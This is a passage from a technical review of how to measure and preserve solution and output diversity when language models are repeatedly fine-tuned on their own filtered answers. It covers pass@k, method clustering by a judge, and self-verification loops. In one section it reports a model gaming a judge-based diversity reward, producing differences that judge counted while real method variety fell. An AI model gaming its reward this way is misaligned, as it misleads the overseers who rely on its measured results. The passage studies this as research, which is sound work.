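Such overlap is common in mathematics. Lee and colleagues estimated that, for the median problem, a correct solution shared about 61% of its words with other correct solutions. They tested several measures on pairs of four-answer sets, where one set contained one more method than the other. Existing measures usually ranked the sets correctly when comparing one method with two, but did much worse when comparing two with three or three with four. Light rewording was enough to make solutions with the same method score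 as more different than solutions with different methods. *Reasoning Path Divergence* (2025) proposes comparing solutions step by step, but in Lee and colleagues' tests this did no better than counting shared pairs of words.

Embedding distance also counts nonsense as diversity. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, asked models to write programs from open-ended descriptions. The base version of Llama 3.1 was the most diverse by embedding distance, although very few of its programs ran without errors. Measuring only accepted answers avoids this problem, but not the problem of shared wording.

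### Clusters of solution methods

Lee and colleagues count two correct solutions as different if they use different mathematical tools, problem setups or representations, such as coordinates instead of classical geometry. GPT-5.2, acting as the judge, sorts up to eight solutions at a time into clusters, then compares one representative of each cluster and merges clusters whose representatives match. Its instructions are to merge doubtful cases, because earlier versions split solutions that differed only in notation.

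To validate the judge, two people labelled each of 80 pairs of solutions. They agreed on 80% of the pairs, and the judge matched the final labels on 85%. On the 64 pairs where the two people agreed, the judge differed only twice. Human agreement was 91% in algebra but 67% in geometry and in counting problems, so in some subjects even people are unsure what counts as a method. Clustering up to 64 solutions to each of 150 problems cost about $7 per model.

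The choice of problems matters as much as the choice of judge. Lee and colleagues looked for problems with at least three workable methods and found only nine among 1,319 grade-school problems from GSM8K. Such problems made up 33% of the harder MATH training set and 49% of OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems. A developer who tracks methods only on GSM8K would therefore see little loss of diversity, because so few of its problems can be solved in several ways.

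Judges can also work with other rules:

- *Poly-EPO* (2026) clusters answers by strategy regardless of whether the final result is right, and puts spurious outputs in a separate bin. This suits a log that includes rejected answers.
- *Planned Test-Time Scaling with Coordinated Reasoning Paths* (2026) counts clusters among all answers and separately measures how widely the correct ones are spread, since superficially different but useless answers inflate the first count.
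- *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) has a judge compare answers in pairs, and repeats the calculation using only answers with faithful reasoning. This would exclude correct results reached by faulty steps. For 16 answers, comparing every pair takes 120 judgements, while the batch method of Lee and colleagues needs three.

Running the code can replace the judge when the outputs are programs. Shypula and colleagues put two programs in the same cluster if they returned the same outputs on every test input. This works for open-ended requests, but if a task has only one correct behaviour, all accepted programs fall into one cluster, and the developer has to compare their structure instead.

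A judge that works well for monitoring can fail as a training reward. Lee and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B a bonus for solutions that a 35-billion-parameter judge placed in small clusters. The table compares this bonus with other training approaches. The pass@32 scores are from OlympiadBench, and GPT-5.2 counted the solution methods on a different set of problems.

| Training | Pass@32 (%) | Average number of methods in 16 correct answers |
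|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 60.3 | 2.30 |
| GRPO | 64.4 | 1.79 |
| DIVER, bonus for varied wording | 65.9 | 1.52 |
| DIVER, bonus for varied equations | 66.7 | 1.88 |
| Bonus from the judge | 65.0 | 1.43 |

The model trained with a bonus for distinct methods ended up with the fewest. The number fell by 18% when measured with the judge that supplied the reward, and by 38% when measured with GPT-5.2, which was not used in training. The model had learned to produce differences that one judge counted as distinct methods, so a team that uses a diversity judge in its reward needs a separate one for monitoring.

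### Estimating the number of methods from a few answers

Suppose a judge sorts 16 answers into clusters of 10, 4 and 2. Applied to the cluster shares, the ESS formula gives 1/0.469, or 2.1 effective types. This is too low as an estimate for the model, because the sum of squared shares includes comparisons of each answer with itself. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, use only pairs of different answers. If M is the number of answers and m the number in each cluster, the estimated probability that two random answers match is

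C = Σ m(m − 1) / [M(M − 1)]

Here the estimate of C is (90 + 12 + 2)/240 = 0.433, and 1/C is about 2.3 effective types. The estimate is unbiased, so 1 − C is an unbiased estimate of heterozygosity.

The reciprocal of C is less reliable than C itself. For the six accepted answers to the odd-numbers problem, with clusters of 3, 2 and 1, it is 3.75, which is more than the three methods observed. If all answers differ, C is zero and the reciprocal is infinite. The developer should therefore average C over many prompts before inverting it. The earlier figure of 2.6 methods for those six answers still correctly describes the training set, but the correction matters for conclusions about the model that produced them.

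Entropy calculated directly from observed shares has the same problem. If a model uses two methods equally often, the true entropy is 0.69 nats. Four answers split 2–2 with probability 6/16, 3–1 with probability 8/16, and 4–0 with probability 2/16. These splits have entropies of 0.69, 0.56 and 0, so the average estimate is 0.54.

The bias is larger when there are more methods. With ten equally common methods, the true entropy is 2.30 nats, but the estimate averages 1.65 with eight answers and 2.23 with 64. If the developer measures only accepted answers, and the number accepted per prompt rises from 8 to 64 as the model improves, the measured entropy will rise by more than a third even if the mix of methods stays the same. This could hide a real loss of diversity. Using the same number of accepted answers for every measurement removes this effect.

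A count of distinct methods needs the same precaution. The 16 answers, in clusters of 10, 4 and 2, contain three methods, while a random subset of eight contains 2.7 on average.

The developer also needs a reference value. Skobelev and colleagues divide the model's probability of a match by a target population's. On three opinion surveys, three of four instruction-tuned models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, so their answers matched much more often than those of people from the same demographic group. On programming problems, however, two of the four models were more varied than human programmers. For contested questions, the developer can use a human reference like this to check whether the model was too narrow or too varied to begin with. For solution methods, the base model's accepted answers are the most convenient reference.

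### Pass@k

Suppose model A solves each problem in half of its attempts at it, while model B always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5. A fails all eight attempts at a problem with probability 0.5⁸, so its pass@8 is 0.996. B's pass@8 is still 0.5, and more attempts would not raise it.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, give an unbiased estimator. If c of n sampled answers to a problem are correct, then

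pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is again the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of possible groups of k answers that contain no correct one. The developer calculates this for each problem and averages the results. With 16 samples, two of them correct, pass@8 is 1 − 3,003/12,870 = 0.77. Inserting the observed success rate of 2/16 into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives only 0.66, and this shortcut is too low on average. Chen and colleagues drew 200 samples per problem to estimate pass@k for k up to 100.

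Pass@k needs only a verifier, but it measures how success is spread over problems, so a model that solves every problem by a single method scores 1. In the table above, all four kinds of training raised pass@32 while the number of methods fell. Pass@k also becomes less useful for comparing models once most problems are solved. In the RL experiment from *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, pass@8 on the training problems soon levelled off and no longer distinguished two algorithms that differed in final accuracy. Guessing can also inflate pass@k. Random answers to multiple-choice questions with four options have a pass@8 of 0.90.

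### Keeping the rounds comparable

Sampling settings can change a diversity measure by as much as training does. Karouzos and colleagues sampled one base model at its recommended temperature of 1.0 and then at 0.6, also changing a setting that excludes unlikely tokens. These changes lowered average embedding distance by 11%, and by 32% on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. The best temperature for pass@k depends on k. In a model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A developer who retunes the temperature every round cannot separate the effect of the new temperature from that of the refit.

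Output length is harder to control because training changes it. The developer can record average length next to every diversity measure and calculate lexical measures on excerpts of equal length.

The prompts should be the same in every round, and the model should not train on them. Lee and colleagues also included only problems for which every version of the 3-billion-parameter model they compared produced at least 16 correct answers. This makes the counts comparable but excludes the hardest problems, where losing a method may do the most harm. Measuring pass@k on those problems can partly make up for their exclusion.

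Even with fixed prompts, the developer has to choose whether to measure diversity over a fixed number of attempts or a fixed number of accepted answers. In the study by Shypula and colleagues, models trained on preferences or with RL produced more distinct working programs per 32 attempts than models with only supervised fine-tuning, but more duplicates among the working programs. The count per 32 attempts reflects the benefit to a user who makes that many attempts. Diversity among accepted answers is better for detecting diversity loss early in a training loop, because the acceptance rate eventually stops rising and can no longer offset the duplicates.

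### Where Olmo 3 lost its diversity

Olmo 3 is a family of open models whose developers released the versions from each stage of training after the base model. Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 of these versions, all with about 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks from mathematics to story writing. They drew 16 answers per prompt at a temperature of 0.6. The models belong to three lines that go back to the same base model:

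- Think went through fine-tuning on reasoning written by two other models, then direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and finally RL.
- Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model and went through the same three stages with data from a wider range of sources.
- RL-Zero went straight from the base model to RL.

The table shows the change in embedding distance at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's value, averaged over the tasks.

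| Line | Fine-tuning | DPO | RL | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The fine-tuning figure for Instruct includes a partial recovery, because this line started from a model that had already lost 62%. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the different patterns mainly to the range of sources in the data. That is plausible, but the starting points also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

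On story prompts, lexical diversity rose from the base model to the final Think model, while semantic diversity fell. EAD rose from 0.23 to 0.80, embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, and the Vendi score fell from 6.9 to 2.6. The trained model's stories were more alike even though their phrasing was more varied, so a team that monitored only n-grams would have recorded a large gain in diversity.

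On tasks with a checkable answer, Karouzos and colleagues measured embedding distance over all answers and over only the correct ones. Losing wrong answers lowers the first figure but not the second, so comparing them helps separate the narrowing needed to earn the reward from any other narrowing. The last column below gives the drop among correct answers divided by the drop among all answers, for the base and final Instruct models.

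| Task | All answers | Correct answers only | Drop that remains among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| MATH, algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| MATH, geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
| IFEval (following format instructions) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| MBPP (code) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
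| HumanEval (code) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

Karouzos and colleagues give 38% as the genuine narrowing on MBPP, but that figure appears to be the share due to lost errors. The percentages are rough in any case, because a prompt enters the second measurement only if the model answered it correctly at least twice. The base model's figures therefore come from fewer and probably easier problems. This matters most for HumanEval, where the base model rarely succeeded.

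The remaining variety among correct answers made majority voting more useful. An RL-Zero model and a Think model that answered without its reasoning step both solved about 49% of the algebra problems at the first attempt, but the RL-Zero model had about twice the embedding distance among correct answers. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the RL-Zero model's accuracy by 15 percentage points and the Think model's by 7.

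These results come from one post-training pipeline in which each line passed through each stage once, so they do not show what happens when a model repeatedly trains on its own selected answers. The measurements also exclude the reasoning that Think models write before they answer, so they could miss different reasoning that leads to similar final answers.

### Text entropy over six generations

Mitchell (2026), in *No Model Required*, repeated the loop without a reward. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 80 long documents, two on each of 40 topics, and was then trained on 40 of them. The resulting model wrote the next 80 and was trained in turn, for six generations. Mitchell compared three ways of choosing the 40: at random, by highest average token entropy, and by highest text entropy, which can be computed without a model.

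Text entropy measures how soon a passage departs from anything earlier in the same document. For each word, Λ is the length of the shortest phrase starting there that has not appeared before. For a document of n words, the estimate in bits per word is

n · log₂ n / Σ Λ

Repetition lengthens the new phrases and lowers the entropy. In a 1,500-word document, an entropy of 1.43 bits per word corresponds to an average Λ of about 7 words, and 0.79 bits to about 13. Scoring a document of this length takes less than 10 milliseconds.

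| After six generations | Random selection | Highest token entropy | Highest text entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text entropy (bits per word) | 0.79 | 1.16 | 1.43 |
| Distinct three-word phrases | baseline | +7% | +42% |
| Vocabulary | baseline | +4% | +30% |
| Repeated four-word phrases | baseline | −3% | −19% |

Selecting by token entropy improved text entropy, but its effects on the other three measures were too small to distinguish from chance. Among the original model's documents, token entropy mostly reflected how familiar the topic was. After one generation, its standard deviation across documents fell from 2.17 to 0.13, leaving almost no variation to rank them by. Selecting by text entropy produced statistically clear improvements on all four measures.

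The benefit was purely lexical. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, fell from 73% to about 65% whichever way Mitchell chose the documents. Text entropy also measures variety only within a single document, so 80 copies of the same varied essay would score well. Joining all answers to a prompt into one text would make repetition between answers count, though Mitchell did not test this. The results support using text entropy to detect repetitive writing, which takes little compute. They provide little evidence about whether selecting for it would preserve different solution methods when a verifier or reward model also selects the answers, as in experiments with reward-filtered rounds.

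### Which measures to use and how often

The easily computed measures are most useful together, because they respond differently to changes in wording, in the spread of success, and in methods. Clustering is the only direct measure of diversity in methods, and using a fixed set of about 150 problems makes it practical to run regularly.

| Measure | What it requires | When it is practical |
|---|---|---|
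| Token entropy | Token probabilities, available during generation | Every round |
| Distinct n-grams and text entropy | The text alone | Every round |
| Embedding distance or Vendi score among accepted answers | A small embedding model | Every round |
| Pass@k for k up to about 16 | A verifier and at least k answers to each held-out problem | Every round |
| Clusters of methods on a fixed set of problems | A judge model, at about $7 per model in Lee and colleagues' study | Every round in short runs, otherwise every few rounds |
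| Pass@k for k of 100 or more | Hundreds of answers per problem | Occasionally |
| Human check of the judge's clusters | People who know the subject | Occasionally, and after any change of judge or task |
| Judge comparison of every pair of answers | 120 judgements per prompt for 16 answers | Mainly research |
| Match probability relative to a human population | Many human answers to the same prompts | Mainly research |

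## What repeated fine-tuning experiments show

Researchers have tracked diversity over several rounds of fine-tuning mainly on mathematics problems with known answers. The experiments from 2023 and 2024 are early evidence, because most used models far weaker than current ones, such as Llama 2 and Mistral-7B.

### Diversity can rise before it levels off

In *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024) ran expert iteration with Llama 2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters on two sets of school-level word problems, GSM8K and SVAMP. In each round they drew 96 answers per problem, removed wrong answers and exact duplicates, added the rest to the answers from earlier rounds, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the pretrained model on the combined set. They stopped when accuracy on held-out problems no longer improved, after at most five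 rounds.

The experiments measured exact diversity, which counts two solutions as different if their text differs at all, and trace diversity, which compares only the sequence of calculations. Both rose over the first two rounds. Trace diversity then levelled off and in some cases fell slightly. Exact diversity kept rising in the larger model until almost every sampled solution had its own wording, so the variety gained in later rounds was in wording rather than calculation.

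The early rise in diversity can be explained by the models' low starting accuracy. These runs began without any human-written training solutions, and the models solved only 3% to 6% of the problems at the first attempt. A model that rarely solves a problem cannot produce many different correct solutions to it. Diversity also rose most in the rounds where accuracy rose most, which fits this explanation.

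Coverage, the share of problems a model can solve given many attempts, also improved. In runs on GSM8K that began with fine-tuning on human-written solutions, pass@96 rose from 72% to 80% for the smaller model and from 84% to 88% for the larger one. But part of the smaller model's gain only reversed a loss during that initial fine-tuning. After half as much fine-tuning on the human-written solutions, its pass@96 was 76%, and it produced an average of 3.7 different correct solutions per training problem, compared with 2.9 after the full amount.

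This loop removed duplicates, kept old answers and restarted from the pretrained model. These three features may have protected diversity, but the experiment does not measure their separate effects on it. Havrilla and colleagues did find the restart crucial for accuracy.

### Better odds on problems already within reach

Diversity fell in a loop without these protections. In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) trained LLaMA-2-7B, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3-8B on mathematics, code and common-sense questions. In each round they sampled 50 answers per problem, checked them against the known solutions and continued training from the previous round's model. They compared fine-tuning on correct answers, DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect answers, and alternating between the two. Accuracy generally rose for four or five rounds, then flattened or dipped. Fine-tuning on correct answers raised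 Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K from 61.8% to 68.9%.

To find out what the gain from later rounds consisted of, the researchers collected the problems that the first-round model had missed but a later version of Mistral-7B solved with its most probable answer. They gave the first-round model up to 64 attempts at each. It solved nearly all of them, so the later rounds had mostly raised the probability of answers the model could already produce. The common-sense questions provide little support for this conclusion, because they have only five options each, and 64 guesses would almost always include the right one. The test also doesn't count problems that the first-round model could solve with many attempts but the later model could not.

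For each problem, Wu and colleagues also measured distinct n-grams, embedding distance and the share of distinct equations, separately for correct and incorrect answers. All three fell over the rounds in both groups. This loss of diversity was probably real, although part of the fall among correct answers could be an artefact of counting. Correct answers become more numerous as accuracy rises, and a larger set of answers repeats more phrases and equations. But scores also fell among incorrect answers, whose shrinking number should have pushed them up. Embedding distance, an average over pairs, doesn't depend on the number of answers in this way.

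In *DIVE*, Qin, Liu and Liu (2025) fine-tuned Mistral-7B for six rounds on GSM8K and on the harder MATH problems, again using the answer key as the verifier. Their baseline combined DPO with ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answer of each pair. Single-attempt accuracy rose by 10 to 12 percentage points on GSM8K and by 2 to 4 on MATH, usually peaking between rounds four and six. The share of problems solved within 50 attempts held steady, but the baseline's answers became less diverse from round to round.

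The steady coverage is more informative on MATH, where the baseline solved about 60% of the problems within 50 attempts and coverage had plenty of room to fall. On GSM8K the baseline solved about 97.5%, so coverage was already close to its ceiling.

Drawing 50 answers per question instead of 10 made the loss of diversity worse. This is compatible with the idea that larger samples reduce drift, because the training set included at most five pairs per question in either case. The larger pool therefore did not raise the limit on how many examples per question could carry a method into the next round. Only questions with both a correct and an incorrect answer yield pairs, and a larger pool is more likely to contain both, so the model probably trained on more pairs per round and changed more as a result.

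The size of the loss depended on the difficulty of the question:

| Share of 50 answers that were correct | Fall in diversity, correct answers | Fall in diversity, incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| 80% or more | 43.8% | 53.4% |
| Under 20% | 19.7% | 25.0% |

If the cause were drift within each question, the pattern would be reversed, because hard questions supply fewer correct answers to train on. The pattern fits better with a bias in the learner, such as a tendency toward uniform writing that spreads across questions through the shared weights. Qin and colleagues also found that correct answers to harder questions are more varied. Newly solved harder questions should therefore raise the model's average diversity, so they cannot explain the decline.

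A fixed pass/fail check also can't explain why both loops kept narrowing for several rounds, since such a check narrows an exactly refitted model only once. That leaves finite sampling and the learner as the most likely causes.

### Gold labels and imperfect judges

These experiments relied on known correct answers (gold labels). In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a model judges its own answers, then replaced the judge to find the cause of the loss of diversity. Their main loop used GSM8K and the four Qwen-1.5 base models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. In each round, the current model answered the questions, reviewed each answer in a short written justification, and labelled it correct or incorrect. The model was then fine-tuned on the answers it had labelled correct.

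They track the quality of the filter with the generation-verification gap:

gap = average accuracy of the accepted answers − average accuracy of all answers

For the 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on the test questions was 53.2%. The answers the filter accepted were 4.1 points more accurate, but on the average question about 43% of them were still wrong.

The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar speed for every model size, though it took four rounds on MATH. After that, filtering no longer improved the training data on average, but further rounds could still cause drift.

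Song, Zhang and colleagues tracked pass@k for the 7-billion-parameter model and found that it rose from round to round for small k but fell for large k. The model had become more reliable on many questions but could no longer solve some others, even with many attempts. The same happened on MATH.

A follow-up experiment repeated the GSM8K loop with two other verifiers, each kept the same in every round. Pass@k at large k still fell with the 72-billion-parameter model as judge, but it did not fall with gold labels, which removed every answer with a wrong final result. Since a fixed judge produced the same loss, changes in the verifier cannot be the main cause, and a stronger judge was not enough to prevent it.

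An imperfect judge can raise average accuracy and reduce coverage at the same time. In an invented example, a model answers an easy question correctly 60% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of its correct answers and 60% of its wrong ones. On a hard question with a tempting wrong answer, the model is right 5% of the time, and the judge accepts 60% of its correct answers and 90% of its wrong ones. If the judge gives fresh verdicts every round and each refit model exactly matches the distribution of accepted answers, the odds of a correct answer are multiplied by 1.5 each round on the easy question and divided by 1.5 on the hard one.

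| | Correct at start | Correct after five rounds | Pass@64 at start | Pass@64 after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 60% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Hard question | 5% | 0.7% | 96% | 36% |
| Average | 32.5% | 46.3% | 98% | 68% |

A team that looked only at average accuracy would see a gain of 14 points.

Song, Zhang and colleagues mention two judge errors that could reduce coverage: rejecting rare correct answers and accepting common wrong ones. Only the second reduces coverage by itself. If the judge never accepted a wrong answer, every training example would have a correct final answer. Rejecting some correct answers would then reduce variety, but the model would still learn to solve the question from the rest. If the judge rejected all of them, the question would add nothing to the training set. When the judge also accepts wrong answers, as in the example, false rejections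 speed up the damage.

The contrast between verifiers is the clearest experimental evidence on the cause of lost coverage, but it comes from one small model and one task. Gold labels also change which questions enter the training set, because questions with no correct sampled answer drop out, whereas an imperfect judge often keeps wrong answers to them. Gold labels cover only the final answer, so filtering on them can't preserve a particular solution method or exclude faulty reasoning that reaches the right number.

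A fixed judge may also become less useful as the model improves. When Song, Zhang and colleagues paired different models as generator and verifier, the gap for a given verifier shrank as the generator became more capable, because better models make errors that are harder to detect. A judge that is good enough in round one may therefore miss a larger share of the remaining errors in round five.

In a newer experiment, accuracy also rose at first and then fell in a loop without gold labels. In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied R-Zero, a self-play method in which one model writes questions and another learns to answer them by RL. The label for each question is the answer that most of the second model's samples agree on. With Qwen3-4B-Base as the starting model, average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6% to 49.1% after three rounds but fell to 42.9% after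 five. Over the run, the share of new questions that GPT-4o judged equivalent to an earlier question rose from 71% to 84%.

This loss of diversity was in the questions rather than the answers, and wrong majority labels may have contributed to the fall in accuracy. Li and colleagues also trained a version that penalised repetition across rounds, and its accuracy rose through all five rounds. This is evidence that repetition helped cause the fall, though this version also retrained on some questions from earlier rounds.

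### Can coverage survive while methods disappear?

The results with gold labels are easier to reconcile if pass@k and diversity are treated separately. Pass@k rose in the experiments of Havrilla and colleagues, stayed steady in those of Qin and colleagues, and did not fall in those of Song, Zhang and colleagues. Yet correct answers grew more alike in the experiments of Wu and colleagues and Qin and colleagues. One possible explanation is that a model can keep at least one way of solving each problem while losing alternatives.

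This could happen because diversity fell most on questions that the model answered correctly at least 80% of the time. On such a question, 50 attempts will almost certainly include a correct one whether the model uses one method or five. Pass@50 depends mainly on hard questions, where diversity fell less.

It is plausible but not established that the variety lost in repeated fine-tuning consisted of different solution methods. Qin and colleagues measured coverage and diversity in the same runs, but their diversity measures, n-grams and embedding distance, both change with wording. The distinct equations used by Wu and colleagues and the calculation traces used by Havrilla and colleagues come closer to measuring diversity of methods. But reordering the steps of one method changes the trace, and two different arguments can use the same equations. The RL experiment by Lee and colleagues gives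 the most direct evidence. Pass@32 rose under GRPO while the number of methods fell, but they measured the two on different problems, and GRPO is not a filtering loop.

A suitable test would run at least five rounds with gold labels on problems that have several workable methods. It would compare equal numbers of correct answers per problem in every round and have people check the judge's clusters. Three results would count against the reading or limit its importance:

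- If the number of methods held steady while embedding distance fell, the loss would be one of wording, and the claim about routes would be wrong.
- If pass@k fell at large k on problems well below the ceiling, coverage would not have survived, even with gold labels.
- If coverage held on problems like those in training but fell on harder or unfamiliar ones, the reading would be correct but give false reassurance.

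Wu and colleagues found tentative evidence of the last result when they trained Mistral-7B on GSM8K and tested it on algebra problems from MATH. Over the rounds, plain fine-tuning and the alternating method reduced accuracy on these less familiar problems. DPO improved overall accuracy but widened the gap between the easiest and hardest problems. These figures are for a single attempt, so they do not show whether the missing solutions had disappeared or only become less likely. Overfitting to the style of GSM8K could also produce these results without any loss of solution methods.

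### Training on correct answers only

*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared several training algorithms on about 860,000 mathematics problems with known answers to see what filtered fine-tuning loses by ignoring rejected answers. In each of several hundred short iterations, the model generated four answers to each of 1,024 problems.

The version of RAFT used here trains on the correct answers. RAFT++ adds a correction for changes in the model while it trains on a batch. It weights each token by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the answer was sampled, and stops raising a token's probability once that ratio exceeds 1.2. Reinforce is a basic RL algorithm that, like GRPO, also lowers the probability of wrong answers. The table gives average accuracy over three benchmarks, with 16 samples per problem.

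| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | LLaMA-3.2-3B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Reinforce | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT++ improved faster than GRPO at first, but it slowed around iteration 100, and GRPO eventually overtook it. RAFT++'s token entropy had fallen much faster than GRPO's on both models, and its gains slowed once entropy settled at a low level. Xiong and colleagues conclude that a low-entropy model explores fewer lines of reasoning and so finds fewer new solutions to learn from.

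The timing fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, so they also tried to change the entropy directly by raising the upper limit on the ratio from 1.2 to 1.28 when training the LLaMA model. A probability above 0.83 cannot rise by 20%, so the limit holds back only less likely tokens, and raising it lets their probabilities increase more. Entropy became more stable, and the modified RAFT++ outperformed the original later in training.

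This is better evidence than the correlation, but the looser limit also lets the model learn more from each unusual correct answer, which could improve accuracy even if entropy had no effect. The test used one model and one alternative limit, and nobody counted how many lines of reasoning the model tried.

Slower progress and lower entropy could also have a common cause. When the model solves a problem 90% of the time, all four sampled answers are correct in 66% of cases. GRPO gets no signal in those cases, but RAFT++ keeps raising the probability of answers the model already gives reliably, which makes the output more uniform and teaches the model little. In support of this, Xiong and colleagues found that removing problems with four correct or four wrong answers made entropy better behaved under Reinforce. A more direct test would be to remove problems with four correct answers from RAFT++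 and see whether progress still slowed at the same level of entropy.

Training on wrong answers does not always help. Reinforce used them and did worse than RAFT++ on both models. Most of GRPO's advantage over Reinforce came from removing problems without any correct answer. The results support monitoring entropy as an early warning in loops that train only on correct answers, but they do not show that raising entropy would restore lost methods.

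### Loops with preference rewards

Preference rewards are graded, so theory predicts that selection will keep narrowing the model in every round. *RAFT* (2023), an early experiment that ranked answers with a reward model, did not show this loss. The version run at a temperature of 1.0 was consistently more diverse than a supervised fine-tuned model. The comparison used lexical measures such as distinct words and word pairs, so it is evidence that a preference loop need not make wording more repetitive, but it is little evidence about the range of ideas or opinions.

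*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a loss of diversity after a single round. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated 100 sets of five story keywords for each of 5,000 titles. A reward model, ArmoRM, scored the sets, and the team fine-tuned Llama on the best one for each title. The fine-tuned model scored higher, but its keywords were significantly less varied. One round of best-of-100 selects as strongly as a little more than three rounds of best-of-4.

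The effect carried over into complete stories. For each title, the original Llama model wrote 16 stories from 16 sets of keywords. With keywords from the fine-tuned model, the average reward rose from 0.1609 to 0.1633, and the number of unique words fell 8%, from 766 to 704. The same model wrote the stories in both cases, so the drop came from less varied keywords. The number of unique words is only an indirect measure of how many plots or themes disappeared.

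A second task used a pass/fail rule instead. The model had to invent a person's first name, city of birth and occupation in a fixed data format, and any output in that format passed. Lanchantin and colleagues measured diversity as the number of distinct values divided by the number of valid outputs. Repeated fine-tuning on freshly sampled valid outputs reduced average diversity from 24.1% to 17.1%, and DPO with fresh samples reduced it to 8.5%.

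Much of the first reduction may reflect the denominator. Only 46% of the original model's outputs were valid, compared with almost all of those from the trained models, and a larger set contains more repeats even if the underlying variety is the same. Multiplying the percentages by the number of valid outputs gives the following counts:

| Training | Valid outputs out of 10,000 | Distinct first names | Distinct cities | Distinct occupations |
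|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,551 | about 1,390 | about 630 | about 1,270 |
| Fine-tuning on fresh valid outputs | 9,954 | about 2,480 | about 690 | about 1,940 |
| DPO with fresh samples | 9,999 | about 1,160 | about 320 | about 1,080 |

After fine-tuning, the model produced more distinct names and occupations. The number of distinct cities rose by only a tenth, even though there were more than twice as many valid outputs, which suggests some narrowing. DPO clearly reduced diversity, since the model produced fewer distinct values of every kind from twice as many valid outputs. Filtering that treats all valid answers alike reduced diversity much less here than training that contrasts accepted answers with rejected ones.

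Neither experiment follows a language model through several rounds of selection by a preference reward. The closest is the ten-round image experiment by Ferbach and colleagues, in which a graded reward made the mix of images increasingly unequal. The result supports the predicted direction of change, but the rate in a language model could be quite different.

### From mathematics to alignment rewards

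Alignment rewards are scores for qualities such as helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty. Some causes of narrowing in the mathematics experiments do not depend on what the reward measures. With either kind of reward, a small training set can miss a rare kind of answer by chance, and a model biased toward common patterns will favor them in essays as well as proofs. So it is reasonable to expect repeated fine-tuning on alignment rewards to lose some variety among equally good answers. The sizes of the effects will probably differ from those in the mathematics experiments, since they already differ between GSM8K and MATH.

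The reassuring result with gold labels applies least to judging whether advice is wise or a refusal is justified, because no answer key exists for either. The loops with imperfect judges are the better comparison. Song, Zhang and colleagues found that models rated their own work generously. When asked for a score from 1 to 10, every model gave 10 most often. Their 72-billion-parameter judge also failed to prevent a loss of coverage on school-level mathematics, where errors are comparatively easy to define. A stronger current judge would make fewer such mistakes, but the experiment does not establish how accurate a judge would have to be for the loss to stop.

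Some alignment tasks may give the judge no useful signal. On factual questions from the Natural Questions data set, filtering by the model's own verdict changed accuracy by less than one point in all four Qwen-2 models. A model that can't produce a fact usually can't recognise it in an answer either. A loop on such questions would train the model on a nearly random selection of its own answers, which risks drift and is unlikely to improve the model. Honesty training that relies on the model's own judgement of facts could have the same problem.

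Loops that use preference rewards may also move further from the base model. Havrilla and colleagues found expert iteration as good as or better than PPO, a standard RL algorithm, in most of their mathematics experiments. They note that earlier studies of preference rewards found PPO better, and suggest that PPO copes better with an unreliable reward because it penalises large departures from the initial model, which expert iteration does not. This explanation is based on comparing separate studies, and a controlled experiment could overturn it.

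Coverage has no clear equivalent for open-ended tasks. In mathematics, a model needs only one working method to solve a problem, so losing other methods can be harmless for a long time. On a contested moral question, a model that still gives one acceptable answer may have lost every other defensible position, and no version of pass@k would detect this. Repeated fine-tuning on preferences can therefore do harm at a stage when repeated fine-tuning on mathematics would still seem harmless. Steady pass@k in mathematics is also no evidence that a model trained on alignment rewards has kept its range of views.

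## Slowing the loss and restoring diversity

Once a kind of answer has vanished from both the model's samples and the training set, the developer can restore it only from a source that still has it, such as an older checkpoint, saved answers or human writing. Other remedies slow the loss but cannot reverse it, and some change the distribution that the loop is heading toward. SMC has a repair that leaves its target distribution unchanged, so it is a useful standard for judging the other remedies.

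### Resample-move

In *Following a Moving Target* (2001), Walter Gilks and Carlo Berzuini proposed a method called resample-move. After each resampling step, the algorithm randomly changes the particles so that copies of the same particle separate. Each change is a Markov step, meaning that it depends only on the particle's current state. The step must also preserve the target distribution, so that particles that follow the target beforehand still follow it afterwards.

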